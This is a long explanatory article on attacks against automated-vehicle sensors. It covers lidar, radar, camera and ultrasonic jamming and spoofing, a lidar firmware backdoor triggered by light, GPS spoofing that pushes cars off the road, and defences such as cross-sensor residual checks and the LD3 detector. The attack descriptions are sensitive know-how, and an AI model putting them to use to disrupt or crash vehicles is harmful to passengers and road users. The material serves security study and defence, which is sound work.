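# Provoking sensor-disagreement alarms to stop automated vehicles

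## How a vehicle compares its sensors and what it does when they disagree

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does part or all of the driving, from keeping a car in its lane on a motorway to running a taxi with nobody at the wheel. The software relies on several kinds of sensor for information about the road and compares their readings to catch faults and attacks. When the readings do not match, many vehicles brake, stop or hand control to a person. This protects the people inside from a faulty sensor, but an attacker can exploit it. Cross-checking sensors often makes deception hard, which means making the vehicle act on a false picture of the world without setting off an alarm. But an attacker who only wants disruption, which means making the vehicle stop, slow, give up its trip or hand over control, may just need to set off the alarm. An alarm that an attacker causes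 to get this response is called a provoked alarm. Provoking one is a form of denial of service, the security term for an attack meant to stop a system from doing its job.

### The sensors

Cameras supply images in which software recognises vehicles, people, signs and traffic lights. They depend on light, and a single camera measures direction much better than distance. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar measures distance in the same way using radio waves. It also measures speed, and it works better than lidar in rain and fog. Satellite positioning systems, such as GPS, calculate the vehicle's location from the arrival times of satellite signals. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller describes a Waymo robotaxi with a lidar rig spinning on its roof and radar signals going out from its bumpers and side panels.

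Jamming overwhelms a sensor's signal with noise, and is called blinding when the sensor is optical. Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal that it processes as real.

### Residuals and thresholds

A consistency check compares what two or more sensors, or a sensor and a model of the vehicle's motion, report about the same thing. The size of the difference is called the residual. If the camera software places the car ahead at 30 metres and the lidar places it at 31, the residual is 1 metre. Both sensors make small errors all the time, so the designer picks a threshold, say 3 metres, and the check raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds it. A check against a motion model works the same way. A car travelling at 20 metres per second should be about 2 metres further on after a tenth of a second, so a satellite fix 15 metres to the side is inconsistent with the model.

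The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed attacks. If ordinary errors follow a bell curve and the designer sets the threshold at three standard deviations, about 0.27% of comparisons will exceed it even when nothing is wrong. At ten independent comparisons a second, that produces a false alarm about every 37 seconds. To reduce false alarms, a designer can raise the threshold, require the mismatch to last, or add up small residuals over time, as the running-sum detector described two sections below does. Each choice still lets some attacks go undetected.

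Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) explains that earlier work had shown a vehicle can recognise false lidar points when they are far out of place in the camera's view. The Duke team instead placed a few false points directly in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight. This shifted the car's apparent position by several metres, and the camera image did not contradict it because a flat picture gives little information about distance. Such deception requires care, but an attacker trying to provoke an alarm wants the sensors to disagree, so a crude false signal may work better.

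Sensors also disagree when nobody is attacking the vehicle. Fortune (2025) reported on videos that Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai showed at a conference, in which the lidar detected people about to enter the road before the cameras did. The robotaxi stopped or steered around them. Any rule that treats a mismatch as a fault has to account for cases like these, where the mismatch comes from one sensor detecting a real hazard first.

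### Which sensor is wrong?

The residual is 10 metres whether the lidar reads 10 metres too far or the camera reads 10 metres too near. Comparing two sensors can therefore show that something is wrong, but not which sensor is wrong.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has used sensor disagreement to argue for fewer kinds of sensor. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. In an August 2025 post, Musk asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025) quotes and disputes the post. It also includes a reply from the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain, who pointed out that sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' readings into one estimate, is not a two-way vote. Fusion weights each reading by how reliable it usually is, and the resulting estimate is better than any single sensor's.

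Husain is right about ordinary noise, but an attacker can introduce a different kind of error. If a camera has a typical distance error of 2 metres and a lidar has one of half a metre, the standard method, which weights each sensor by the inverse of its squared error, gives the lidar about 94% of the weight. A spoofed lidar reading that is 10 metres off then shifts the combined estimate by 9.4 metres, unless a consistency check rejects it first. The more accurate a sensor normally is, the more a false reading from it distorts the estimate. Musk's question is therefore fair for two sensors, but removing one ends the disagreement without removing the error, which becomes harder to detect.

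A third sensor can help the vehicle identify which reading is faulty. If a camera, lidar and radar all measure the distance to the same car and only the lidar is off by 10 metres, the camera and radar still agree, which suggests that the lidar is wrong. The vehicle can then ignore the lidar and drive on with the other two. To make the vehicle accept a false distance, an attacker would have to shift two sensors' readings by the same amount in the same direction. If the two errors don't match, no two sensors agree, and the vehicle raises an alarm.

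This works only for things that all three sensors measure. Neither lidar nor radar can detect the colour of a traffic light. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* quotes Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov as saying that the sensor types are "not backups to each other", because each contributes something the others lack. Spencer Hallyburton, the lead author of the Duke study, thought stereo cameras, which measure distance by comparing two overlapping views, would make a better check on lidar. But he said that in 2022 nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether the two agree, or what to do if they do not.

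### Three rules for a camera and a lidar

A vehicle's policy for handling sensor disagreement determines what an attacker can gain. The table covers the simplest case, in which a car has one camera and one lidar and an attacker can interfere with only one of them. "Fallback" here means what the vehicle does when it can no longer drive normally.

| Rule | Attacker adds a false object to one sensor | Attacker hides a real object from one sensor |
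|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor detects an obstacle | The car brakes for nothing | No gain, because the other sensor still triggers the brakes |
| Brake only if both detect it | No gain, because the car drives on | The car may hit the object |
| Brake if both detect it, go to fallback if they disagree | The car goes to fallback and stops | The car goes to fallback and stops |

A vehicle that brakes only when both sensors report an object gives the smoothest ride but has the worst failure, because it can hit an object that one sensor misses. Engineers call a failure that ends in unsafe motion fail-dangerous and one that ends in a stop fail-safe. A vehicle that goes to fallback when its sensors disagree avoids that collision, but any attack on one sensor then makes it stop. A vehicle that brakes when either sensor reports an object also avoids the collision, but it treats a false object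 as real, and its records don't mark the event as suspicious.

The same tradeoff exists without an attacker. In an invented example, each sensor independently reports a non-existent obstacle once in 100 occasions and misses a real one once in 100. Braking when either sensor reports an obstacle causes a needless stop about once in 50 empty-road occasions and misses a real obstacle once in 10,000. Braking only when both report one causes a needless stop once in 10,000 and misses a real obstacle about once in 50. Going to fallback when the sensors disagree misses as few real obstacles as braking on either report and stops the car needlessly about as often, but it also sends the car to fallback in about one in 50 encounters with a real obstacle, where plain braking might have let the trip continue. Real errors are rarely independent, since fog, for example, can affect both sensors.

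Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, simulated the "either" rule with a radar and a camera. A car at 25 km/h approached a pedestrian who stepped out from behind stationary vehicles while an attacker jammed the radar. With radar alone, the car detected the pedestrian only at a distance close to zero and hit them, but it stopped safely when the camera's detections were added. They also varied how many detections the software needed before it accepted an object. Waiting for nine detections in twelve sensing periods helped screen out false objects but used up stopping distance, and it led to more crashes than accepting an object after two detections in two periods. With the shorter wait, the car sometimes braked too soon.

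### Fallback with and without a driver

The usual vocabulary for what comes next is in J3016, the engineering body SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It sorts driving automation into levels. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must cope by itself.

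J3016 defines fallback as the response to a system failure or to leaving the conditions the system was designed for. A person performing the fallback may keep driving manually or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 or 5 system performing the fallback can only bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

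J3016 has no separate entry for disengagement, which is the automation switching off or handing control to a person, but it describes when this happens at each level. With a driver on board, disengagement can be the whole response. In one J3016 example, a lane-keeping feature loses a camera, displays a malfunction message and switches itself off, and the driver must steer at once. In another, a Level 3 system with a failed radar requests that the person take over, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds. Those seconds matter for the third rule in the table because a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres in each of them. A request to take over is therefore poor protection against a real obstacle that only one sensor has detected, unless the car also brakes.

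A Level 4 system disengages only after a driver has taken over or it has reached a minimal risk condition, and in a car without a driver only the second is possible. In an example from SAE International's J3016, a driverless car in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. But the definition also allows a stop in the current path of travel, so "minimal risk condition" covers both a car on a hard shoulder and a car standing in a live lane. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) discusses this ambiguity. If a catastrophic fault disables the automated driving system, the vehicle may still have a last-resort function that stops it wherever it is, which SAE International classifies separately as a failure mitigation strategy.

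J3016 imposes no requirements. Its definition of a system failure covers malfunctions that prevent reliable driving, and the manufacturer decides whether a mismatch between two apparently healthy sensors counts as one.

### Four routes to an unwanted stop

A stationary robotaxi looks much the same whatever stopped it. Four quite different things may have happened inside.

- The vehicle's diagnostics reported a sensor as failed, for instance because jamming left it with no usable signal.
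- The sensors delivered readings that looked normal one by one, but a residual exceeded its threshold and raised a mismatch alarm.
- The vehicle accepted a false object as real and braked for it, which is phantom braking.
- The sensors reported the scene correctly, and an over-cautious planner, the software that chooses path and speed, stopped for something harmless.

Only the failed-sensor report and the mismatch are alarms, so only these two can be provoked alarms. Phantom braking is deception that ends in disruption, and it need not involve fallback. Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have, intervenes for a moment and leaves the driver in charge. J3016 includes an example of the planner's case, in which a driverless car stops for an object that turns out to be an empty bag. The remedy is remote assistance, in which staff at a distance advise a driverless vehicle that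 has sent a request for help. In this example, a person looks through the cameras and tells the car that it can proceed.

The distinction matters because fixing one problem can make the other worse. A stricter consistency check may catch a false object that would have caused phantom braking, but still stop the car by raising a mismatch alarm.

### From a sensor error to the brakes

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 papers on how sensor attacks disrupt autonomous vehicles in *SoK*. For each attack, they drew a graph linking the interference to errors in the vehicle's software, and those errors to a physical effect such as a collision or hard braking. Each link depends on a condition. For example, an error may have to be precise, last over many sensor frames, or concern something close to the car.

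Zhang and colleagues use the example of a vehicle that exists only in spoofed lidar data, which could make a car brake in two ways. In the first, the object detector detects a vehicle just ahead and the planner brakes hard. They consider this often impractical because spoofing an object within about 5 metres remains difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors. In the second, the false vehicle appears at medium range and seems to move. Tracking software links the detections from frame to frame, which smooths over gaps in the attack. Prediction software then forecasts that the false vehicle will be in the car's way, and the planner brakes in response. Both ways require the lidar data to outweigh the camera data during sensor fusion.

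Two experts drew each graph by hand and settled their differences by discussion, so a path in a graph represents an attack they judged possible, not a measure of how often it would succeed. A link in a graph can also fail because of how real software works. For example, Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, smooths the tracks of other vehicles before predicting their motion and may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving.

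Zhang and colleagues treat consistency checks as a defence that works because most attacks are imprecise or intermittent. But a false object that flickers, or that the camera data contradict, may still raise the residual above its threshold and set off an alarm, even though it fails to deceive the vehicle. Their list of possible errors and effects includes braking, stalling and persistent blocking of an intersection, but no alarm or fallback, so the graphs do not show this route to a stop. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, researchers had tested only 4 against a vehicle model that fused its sensors. The published tests of the other 55 do not establish whether a second sensor would have let the error through, suppressed it or set off an alarm.

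## Jammed and silenced sensors: a Tesla in 2016 and a tactical vehicle in 2026

An attacker who disables one of a vehicle's sensors may stop the vehicle or cause a crash, depending largely on what the software receives in place of the normal readings. In 2016, researchers jammed the parking sensors of a Tesla Model S. The sensors kept delivering readings that looked normal, and the car drove into obstacles without raising an alarm. In 2026, researchers at Duke University shut down the lidar of a tactical autonomous vehicle, which drives itself along a route of GPS waypoints. The lidar stopped delivering data altogether, and the vehicle made an emergency stop.

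### Laboratory tests in 2015

In 2015, before the Tesla tests, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues named three possible motives for an attacker in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*: to cause damage such as an accident, to disrupt traffic, or to force a car into its minimal risk condition, which they took to be a safe stop on the shoulder. They then used inexpensive equipment indoors to interfere with a Mobileye camera, which warns drivers of cars and pedestrians ahead, and an ibeo lidar.

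A camera needs a moment to adjust its exposure when the light changes. In one test in a dark room, a sudden light washed out almost the whole Mobileye image and left the camera without a usable picture for 5.3 seconds, including about 0.3 seconds of recovery after the light went off. Under a laser pointer, the image did not recover. The team also played dashcam footage to the camera while a simulator reported a speed of 130 km/h. The Mobileye display showed the car ahead until the laser came on, then went blank. A driver would have lost the collision warnings, and only the blank display would have suggested a fault.

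In the lidar test, Petit and colleagues detected the sensor's pulses and sent back delayed imitations. The lidar stood one metre from a wall, and the imitations made false walls appear at 40, 50 and 70 metres. Its tracking software classified them as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars, but it gave one false wall three different identities in under half a second. The software could track at most 65 objects, so enough false ones might have kept it from tracking real ones.

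The team had not connected either device to a vehicle, so they could not tell whether a car would brake, stop or carry on. They believed that the automated vehicles of the time would also fail to notice the false input. As one defence, they suggested that the lidar skip a pulse now and then. If an echo arrives when the lidar has sent nothing, the light must have come from another source, possibly an attacker.

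### Why the Tesla drove into obstacles

In 2016, Yan, Xu and Liu moved from bench tests to tests on real cars in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*. Their clearest results concern ultrasonic parking sensors. These sensors send out a short pulse of sound too high for people to hear and time the first echo. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so an echo from an obstacle one metre away returns after roughly 6 milliseconds. To ignore background noise, the sensor registers an echo only if it is louder than a threshold.

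The team jammed eight models of ultrasonic sensor in the laboratory with continuous ultrasound. Some reported zero distance, meaning an obstacle within 10 centimetres. These sensors use a fixed threshold, which the jamming exceeds as soon as they start receiving, so they register an echo that seems to have returned almost instantly.

Other models reported the maximum distance, as they do when nothing is there. These sensors raise their detection threshold in noisy surroundings. Because the jamming lasts for the whole listening period, the sensor treats it as background noise and raises the threshold above the real echo.

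The same jamming could therefore produce a reading of zero, which would probably stop a self-parking car, or a reading of maximum distance, which would let it continue. When Yan and colleagues jammed the sensors on cars from Audi, Volkswagen, Ford and Tesla, the cars stopped detecting the obstacle and gave no warning. The team inferred from this that the sensors adapt to noise. That design prevents a false alarm at every loud sound, but it also made the sensors fail-dangerous under jamming. The cars' software had no fault to report, because "nothing within range" is a valid reading.

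Each time the jamming began, the Tesla's dashboard replaced the distance display with a default screen showing tyre pressures. The distances came back when the jamming ended. An attentive driver might have noticed they were missing. A person was less likely to make up for the missing warning when the car was parking itself or using Summon, a feature that parks it with the driver standing outside. Under jamming, the Tesla hit obstacles in both modes. The researchers could jam the parking display from 10 metres away, but they had to be within about a metre to make the self-parking car hit things.

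Comparing the ultrasonic sensors with one another might not have raised an alarm. A car combines readings from neighbouring sensors to locate an obstacle, but a nearby jammer can push several of them to the same reading, and the residual between them would then be close to zero. Comparing them with a sensor that does not use sound would have had a better chance of raising one.

### What the radar and camera tests left open

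For the radar test, the Tesla stood two to three metres from a cart of equipment, which the dashboard displayed as a car. The displayed car vanished as soon as Yan and colleagues switched on the jamming and reappeared when they switched it off. This happened every time, whether Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on or off. With Autopilot on, the jamming worked from farther away and over a wider angle. The team suspected that Autopilot changed the radar's detection threshold.

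They describe no warning and no disengagement. But the car never moved, so the test did not show whether Autopilot would have braked, handed over control or driven on towards a real vehicle. It is also unclear what the Tesla's camera contributed, since it may never have recognised the cart as a car.

The team tested a camera on a bench, not in a car. A bright LED aimed straight at the camera whited out the whole image, and a laser did the same for about three seconds. A few seconds of laser light from within half a metre permanently damaged the image sensor. Infrared light, which had blinded the Mobileye camera a year earlier, had no effect on this one, and the team attributed this to a filter. They predicted that a blinded camera could make a car drift off course or brake hard, but they did not test either outcome.

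Tesla told Forbes in 2016 that it could not reproduce any real-world case that put its drivers at risk, and said it would not update its cars in response. Wenyuan Xu, who led the research, agreed that such attacks were unlikely outside the laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Hack Tesla S's Autopilot System* quotes Xu on the worst case, in which a car in self-driving mode relies on a jammed radar and fails to detect an obstacle ahead. The experiments are evidence of a collision risk at parking speed, but the worst case at higher speed remained conjecture.

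The Tesla had no alarm for a jammed parking sensor, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the car would have needed a false obstacle instead. Yan and colleagues made ultrasonic sensors report obstacles that were not there, although the readings mostly varied at random. They describe the effect on the parking display but do not say whether a self-parking Tesla stopped for it.

### Three outcomes from one compromised lidar

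Spencer Hallyburton, who led the 2022 Duke work on false lidar points, later studied an attacker with much deeper access. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) planted malicious code in a lidar's firmware, the software that runs inside the sensor. Engineers from the manufacturer, Ouster, helped them do this in a closed test environment, so the experiment shows what such code could do once installed but is not evidence of a flaw in the lidars Ouster sells. A real attacker would first need access to the supply chain, the update system or the maintenance workshop.

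The code lay dormant until a handheld device sent a brief coded light signal. The lidar picked up the signal along with its ordinary returns, and the code recognised it as a command. The light only had to start the attack, whereas jamming stops working when the jammer goes away. Indoors, the trigger worked from about 150 feet (45 metres), even when the light reflected off walls and ceilings. Outdoors, it worked from 300 feet (90 metres) and on a lidar passing at about 35 mph (56 km/h). These distances come from a selection of successful trials, and Hallyburton and Pajic give no success rates. The signal did not pass through the window of a commercial building, and ambient light outdoors occasionally activated the code.

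They then used the trigger from about 100 feet (30 metres) away on a deployed tactical vehicle. The vehicle had cameras and the same model of lidar, and ran its normal production software. The attacker could choose between three effects.

The code put the lidar into an error state, which stopped it from publishing its point cloud. The vehicle's health report registered the missing data, and the vehicle made an emergency stop even though the camera showed a clear path. According to Hallyburton and Pajic, only a low-level forensic inspection could have distinguished the attack from an ordinary fault.

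The code added fake people to the point cloud, along with the empty areas that real people would leave behind them. The vehicle tried to steer around them, but the code kept adding more, so the vehicle could not get clear and aborted its mission. An attacker can also create false obstacles from outside the sensor, for example with mirrors or projectors.

The code deleted the returns from a traffic barrel in the vehicle's path and left the rest of the data stream normal. The vehicle drove into the barrel, which it would otherwise have detected and avoided.

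Hallyburton and Pajic demonstrated each of the three outcomes once, under supervision. This shows that all three are possible on this vehicle, but not how often attempts would succeed. They have not released video of the vehicle tests because of confidentiality obligations to a partner.

In separate tests of how convincing the false people were, an object detector that the researchers had adapted for the purpose classified one as a person in 77% of the frames of a long recording. In another scene, the point density on the false person was within 5% of that on real pedestrians, so a filter that looks for unnatural density would have had little basis for rejecting it.

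### An alarm without a comparison

The emergency stop resulted from a provoked alarm, but the vehicle did not need to compare sensors to raise it. Health monitoring checks whether a sensor is working, for instance whether its data arrive on time and whether its temperature and voltage are normal. It needs no second sensor and produces no residual. The alarm was correct, because the lidar had stopped working, but it did not show that somebody had stopped the lidar on purpose. If a maintenance crew restarted the lidar and sent the vehicle out again, the malicious code could still be there.

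The same monitoring did not help with the barrel. The lidar was still publishing packets with the right format and timing, and only their content was false. Like the Tesla ten years earlier, the tactical vehicle received well-formed data that showed free space where there was an obstacle, and drove into it. The two vehicles responded in opposite ways to losing a sensor because only one of the losses was detectable by software. The experiments do not show that the newer vehicle handled false readings any better.

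A consistency check could in principle have caught the missing barrel, since the vehicle's unaltered camera observed the same scene. Hallyburton and Pajic did not look inside the software that combined the sensors' data, but they think it relied heavily on the lidar to locate nearby obstacles. They rank comparisons between sensors below measures that protect the lidar itself, such as verifying that it runs only approved code, partly because a disagreement may not show which sensor is compromised. That matters less if the vehicle only has to stop before it hits something. If this vehicle had gone to fallback when its sensors disagreed, it might have stopped before the barrel, but Hallyburton and Pajic did not test this or any other defence.

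This attacker could use the handheld device to cause either a stop or a collision. The argument that cross-checking turns deception into disruption does not cover this case, because it is about attackers who settle for a stop after failing to deceive the vehicle. An attacker who can cause either might prefer a stop, which strands the vehicle at a chosen place and looks like a breakdown, whereas a collision is more likely to start an investigation. An unexplained stop is therefore poor evidence that the vehicle's defences worked, since whoever caused it may also have been able to cause a crash.

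### Jamming current lidars

An attacker can jam a lidar without malicious code by flooding the sensor with light. The lidar wrongly registers the strongest pulses as its own returns. It keeps publishing points, but at random distances, and they obscure the real objects.

Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable pattern, which makes precise spoofing harder but has not stopped jamming. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an attack that uses rapid laser pulses to remove objects from the data of newer lidars. The attacker does not have to synchronise these pulses with the lidar's own, a requirement that limited earlier methods.

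In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of jamming on a production-ready lidar they had developed with a major supplier. They ran three object detectors on its data and scored their accuracy on a standard measure where 100 is perfect. When the lidar was stationary, the detectors scored between 44 and 67 without jamming and at most 0.1 with it. In driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h, none scored above 0.7 under jamming.

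The same researchers found a way to recover much of the lost scene from the raw light signal, which lidars normally discard after picking out its strongest peak. Many lidars use several receivers at once. The attacker's light reaches all of them in the same pattern, while real echoes differ because each laser beam hits a different spot. A neural network trained to recognise this difference recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving. Yoshida and colleagues have not yet established how often the method adds nonexistent objects during real driving.

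They recommend running the method only after a separate detector has found jamming. Jamming is usually easy to notice because it abruptly changes the density of the point cloud. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Suzuki and others in which a detector recognised jamming at least 90% of the time, even at cruising speed. That is much better than the silence of the 2016 parking sensors, but up to one attack in ten could still go unnoticed. Yoshida and colleagues also point out that detecting an attack does not make the car safe. The car still has to slow down or reach a secure place, possibly with poor information about obstacles because its lidar is jammed.

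### Quieter ways to remove an obstacle

An attacker can also delete part of the scene. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, used laser pulses to create false echoes extremely close to a lidar. The lidar favored these strong echoes over the weaker ones from real objects. Driving software then discarded the false echoes because it filters out anything so near the sensor, which left no points in that direction. The attack could clear a sector 45 degrees wide. Against a car moving at 5 km/h, it removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%.

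Adding a camera did not reliably make up for the missing points. In three systems that combined camera and lidar data, the attack lowered obstacle detection by 43% to 76%. In a driving simulator, under ideal conditions for the attacker, it led to collisions with a pedestrian at a crossing and with a stopping vehicle.

Cao and colleagues proposed two ways to detect the loss and tested them on synthetic data and recordings of real attacks. Fake shadow detection caught 91.2% of attacks but raised a false alarm in 17.5% of harmless cases. Azimuth-based detection caught all the attacks and raised a false alarm in only 0.02% of harmless cases. Even the lower false alarm rate could be a problem for a vehicle that stops at every alarm. If each case were one lidar frame and the lidar produced ten frames a second, a 0.02% rate would mean a false alarm about every eight minutes, and a 17.5% rate would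 mean almost two a second.

### Faking a fault inside the lidar

Many lidars monitor their own temperature, voltage and motor speed, partly to protect people's eyes, because a stalled motor could leave the laser pointing at one spot. In a typical design, a minor fault puts the lidar into a warning state with reduced performance, and a severe fault shuts it down. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used electromagnetic interference to fake such faults, so that the lidar's own protection disabled it.

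They worked most closely with the VLP-16, an older rotating lidar that is popular in security research. Under interference, its temperature reading swung between −200 and 150 °C when it should have been about 40 °C, and its points disappeared. At another frequency, the recorded rotation speed fell from 600 to 19 revolutions per minute, and the lidar switched itself off. Even after the interference ended, it stayed off until someone restarted it.

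Strong interference can also overwhelm the lidar's receiver without triggering a fault alarm. To tell the two mechanisms apart, Jin and colleagues slowly reduced the interference. At some frequencies the points came back gradually, as they would if the receiver were recovering. At others they came back all at once, which suggested that a fault condition had cleared.

Two of the five lidar models tested shut down, both older designs. The antenna had to be within 30 centimetres of one and 50 centimetres of the other, so an attacker would probably have to approach a stationary car, for instance at a red light. Removing points was easier and worked at least partly on all five models. On the VLP-16, it could hide a car from up to 5.5 metres away. In tests with the VLP-16 on a car moving at under 10 km/h, the attack hid its target in 87.2% of frames when the attacker followed the car and in 83.5%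 when the attacker waited at the roadside.

Jin and colleagues have not tried this on a commercial automated vehicle, which might respond to each of the two effects differently. A lidar that shuts down stops sending data, and it was a loss of data that halted the tactical vehicle. If the lidar only discards points, it keeps sending data, and the vehicle could mistake the gaps for free space. The VLP-16's diagnostic interface showed the impossible temperatures, so a vehicle that monitored it could treat the gaps as a fault and stop, while one that used only the point cloud might drive on.

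## False GPS signals and a defence that stops the car in its lane

A driverless car keeps to its lane mainly by comparing its position with a detailed map, so it needs to know that position to within centimetres. In 2020, researchers showed that false GPS signals could shift the estimated position sideways until the car left the road. In 2023, two of them and new co-authors published a defence that detected every attack in their tests and responded by stopping the car. An attacker who only wanted the car to stop would therefore have succeeded in every one of those tests.

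### How false GPS signals take over

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) studies the positioning software in Baidu's Apollo. The software combines GPS, motion sensors that measure acceleration and turning, and a lidar locator that matches laser scans to a stored map. A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging such data, predicts the car's next position from the motion sensors and corrects the prediction with the GPS and lidar positions. The less certain the prediction is, the larger the correction. The filter also runs a consistency check. If a GPS or lidar position is too far from the prediction, given the uncertainty in both, the filter ignores it or uses only part of it.

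This usually protects the car. Shen and colleagues looked for the largest sideways error that false GPS could cause at different points of a recorded drive, and 71% of the results were under 50 centimetres. They estimate that it takes about 90 centimetres to push a car off a local road and 2.4 metres to push it into oncoming traffic. But in a few cases the error grew past 2 metres. Sensor noise had made the prediction uncertain, so the false GPS position pulled the estimate far from the lidar position. The consistency check then rejected the lidar data because they now disagreed with the estimate. The team calls this the take-over effect.

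In their attack, FusionRipper, the attacker cannot predict such a moment and has to wait for one. The attacker follows the car and shifts its GPS position slightly to one side. If the car starts to drift, the filter is vulnerable, and the attacker increases the shift faster and faster. The car steers to keep its estimated position at the lane centre, so a false shift to the right moves the real car to the left.

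The team tested the attack by altering the GPS data in six recorded drives, not by broadcasting false signals at a real car. They allowed up to two minutes per attempt and used the best settings for each recording. FusionRipper produced a position error large enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and one large enough to put it on the wrong side of the road in at least 91.3%, in under 35 seconds on average. On the one recording where the team tried random false positions, the rates were 3.7% and 0.2%. In a simulator, a car running the complete Apollo system hit a barrier and a stop sign even though its obstacle detection was running.

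Apollo's was the only production-grade software of this kind the team could obtain, so they could not say whether other companies' cars were vulnerable. In a Synced (2021) article, the researchers reported contacting 29 companies, of which 17 were investigating and one had begun working on a fix. As a stopgap, they recommended that cars detect the attack, for example with camera-based lane detection, and make an emergency stop.

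### Comparing the position with the lane lines

LD3, the defence from *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023), puts that recommendation into practice. It calculates the car's distance from the centre of its lane in two ways, once from the filter's position and the map, and once from the lane lines in the camera image. The residual is the difference between the two distances.

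Many ordinary cars already use lane detection to stay in their lane. Driverless systems generally do not use it for positioning, because it gives only the position within the lane. This separation makes it useful as a check, since false GPS signals do not affect the camera. The lidar locator was also largely independent of the lane lines. It stayed about as accurate when the team erased or moved the markings in lidar recordings.

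LD3 adds up the residuals with a running-sum detector, also known as CUSUM:

S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + |r(i)| − b)

Here |r(i)| is the size of the residual in the i-th comparison, S(i) is the running sum, which starts at zero, and b is an allowance for ordinary error. Each comparison adds |r(i)| to the sum and subtracts b, but the sum never falls below zero. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold.

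Suppose b is 0.6 metres and the threshold is 3. A steady residual of 1.0 metre adds 0.4 to the sum with each sample. The sum reaches 2.8 on the seventh sample and 3.2 on the eighth, which sets off the alarm. At 20 comparisons a second, that takes 0.4 seconds. A steady residual of 0.5 metres never sets it off, because it is smaller than the allowance. A single error of 2 metres raises the sum to 1.4, which falls back to zero over the next three samples if the residual returns to zero.

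Shen and colleagues used the same allowance but a threshold of only 0.1, so a single residual above 0.7 metres sets off the alarm. They could use a detector that reacts this quickly because the residual always stayed below 0.6 metres in their recordings of normal driving.

An attacker who wants to avoid the alarm is therefore limited to an error of about 0.7 metres, roughly enough to touch a lane line. The team also considered an attacker who knows where the camera's lane measurement will be wrong and can shift the position at that instant. Even with a rare, large camera error, this attacker could reach only 1.14 metres on the local roads and 1.29 metres on the highways. Leaving the road would take 1.3 and 1.9 metres respectively, because the lanes in these recordings were wider than those assumed in 2020. LD3 therefore limits the error an attacker can cause without detection, and trying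 to exceed that limit makes the car stop.

### How well it detects attacks

Shen and colleagues tested LD3 on 562 FusionRipper attacks, 344 on local roads and 218 on highways. It detected all of them, on average before the error reached half a metre, and raised no false alarms on the same recordings without an attack. After each alarm, the simulated car braked at 4 m/s². In four attacks, all on a highway, the car crossed a lane line but returned to its lane before it stopped.

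The 562 attacks are different starting moments in only four recorded drives, and the team chose the detector's settings to work well on those same drives. The detector also scored perfectly on a separate night-time drive of about 25 kilometres, which had 98 stretches with an attack and 98 without. But zero false alarms in 25 kilometres is statistically compatible with a true rate of about one every 8 kilometres, which would be intolerable in a taxi, and only a much longer test could rule that out.

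The detector's performance also depends on what it compares. As a baseline, the team used SAVIOR, an earlier defence for drones and small robots that predicts a vehicle's position from its steering and throttle commands. They fed the differences between these predictions and GPS into a running-sum detector. On cars, this baseline did only slightly better than random guessing. On one winding route, SAVIOR's motion model was off by more than a metre on average within a second, almost as much as the errors it had to detect.

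Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, also compared lane lines with a map, but they used the GPS position directly instead of the filter's output. In their tests of gradually growing attacks, a running-sum detector missed 15% of what it should have flagged, and 27% of what it flagged was harmless. A neural network trained on normal residuals missed 10%, and only 2% of what it flagged was harmless. These tests used different data and attacks, so they do not contradict the LD3 results, but they suggest a perfect score is hard to reproduce in other conditions.

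### Why braking alone was not enough

Shen and colleagues also tried a simpler response to a detected attack, in which the car brakes at the maximum rate but keeps steering by the filter's position estimate. On the main highway recording, the car needed about 7 seconds to stop. During that time, the false GPS signals kept increasing the error, and the car kept steering to correct it. In over 75% of these cases, the car ended up more than 1.9 metres off centre, far enough to leave the road, even though the detector had recognised the attack in time. On local roads, the car was much slower when the alarm went off and stopped in under a second on average, so the error had little time to grow.

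While braking, LD3 combines the positions from the filter and the camera, giving less weight to whichever has recently reported larger distances from the lane centre. It doesn't rely on the camera alone because the attacker might have tampered with the lane lines instead of the GPS. If the filter's distances add up to four times the camera's, this part of the calculation doubles the filter's uncertainty and halves the camera's. The camera would then get about 80% of the weight if nothing else affected the weights. An attacker therefore loses influence by shifting the position further, and has only a few seconds to exploit a smaller shift before the car stops.

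The team then ran LD3 in a simulator where the car responded to its own steering. In ten attacks on each of four routes, LD3 stopped the car in its lane every time. With braking alone, the car stopped across a lane line or hit a kerb or lane divider. With no defence, it fell off the road or hit something on all four routes.

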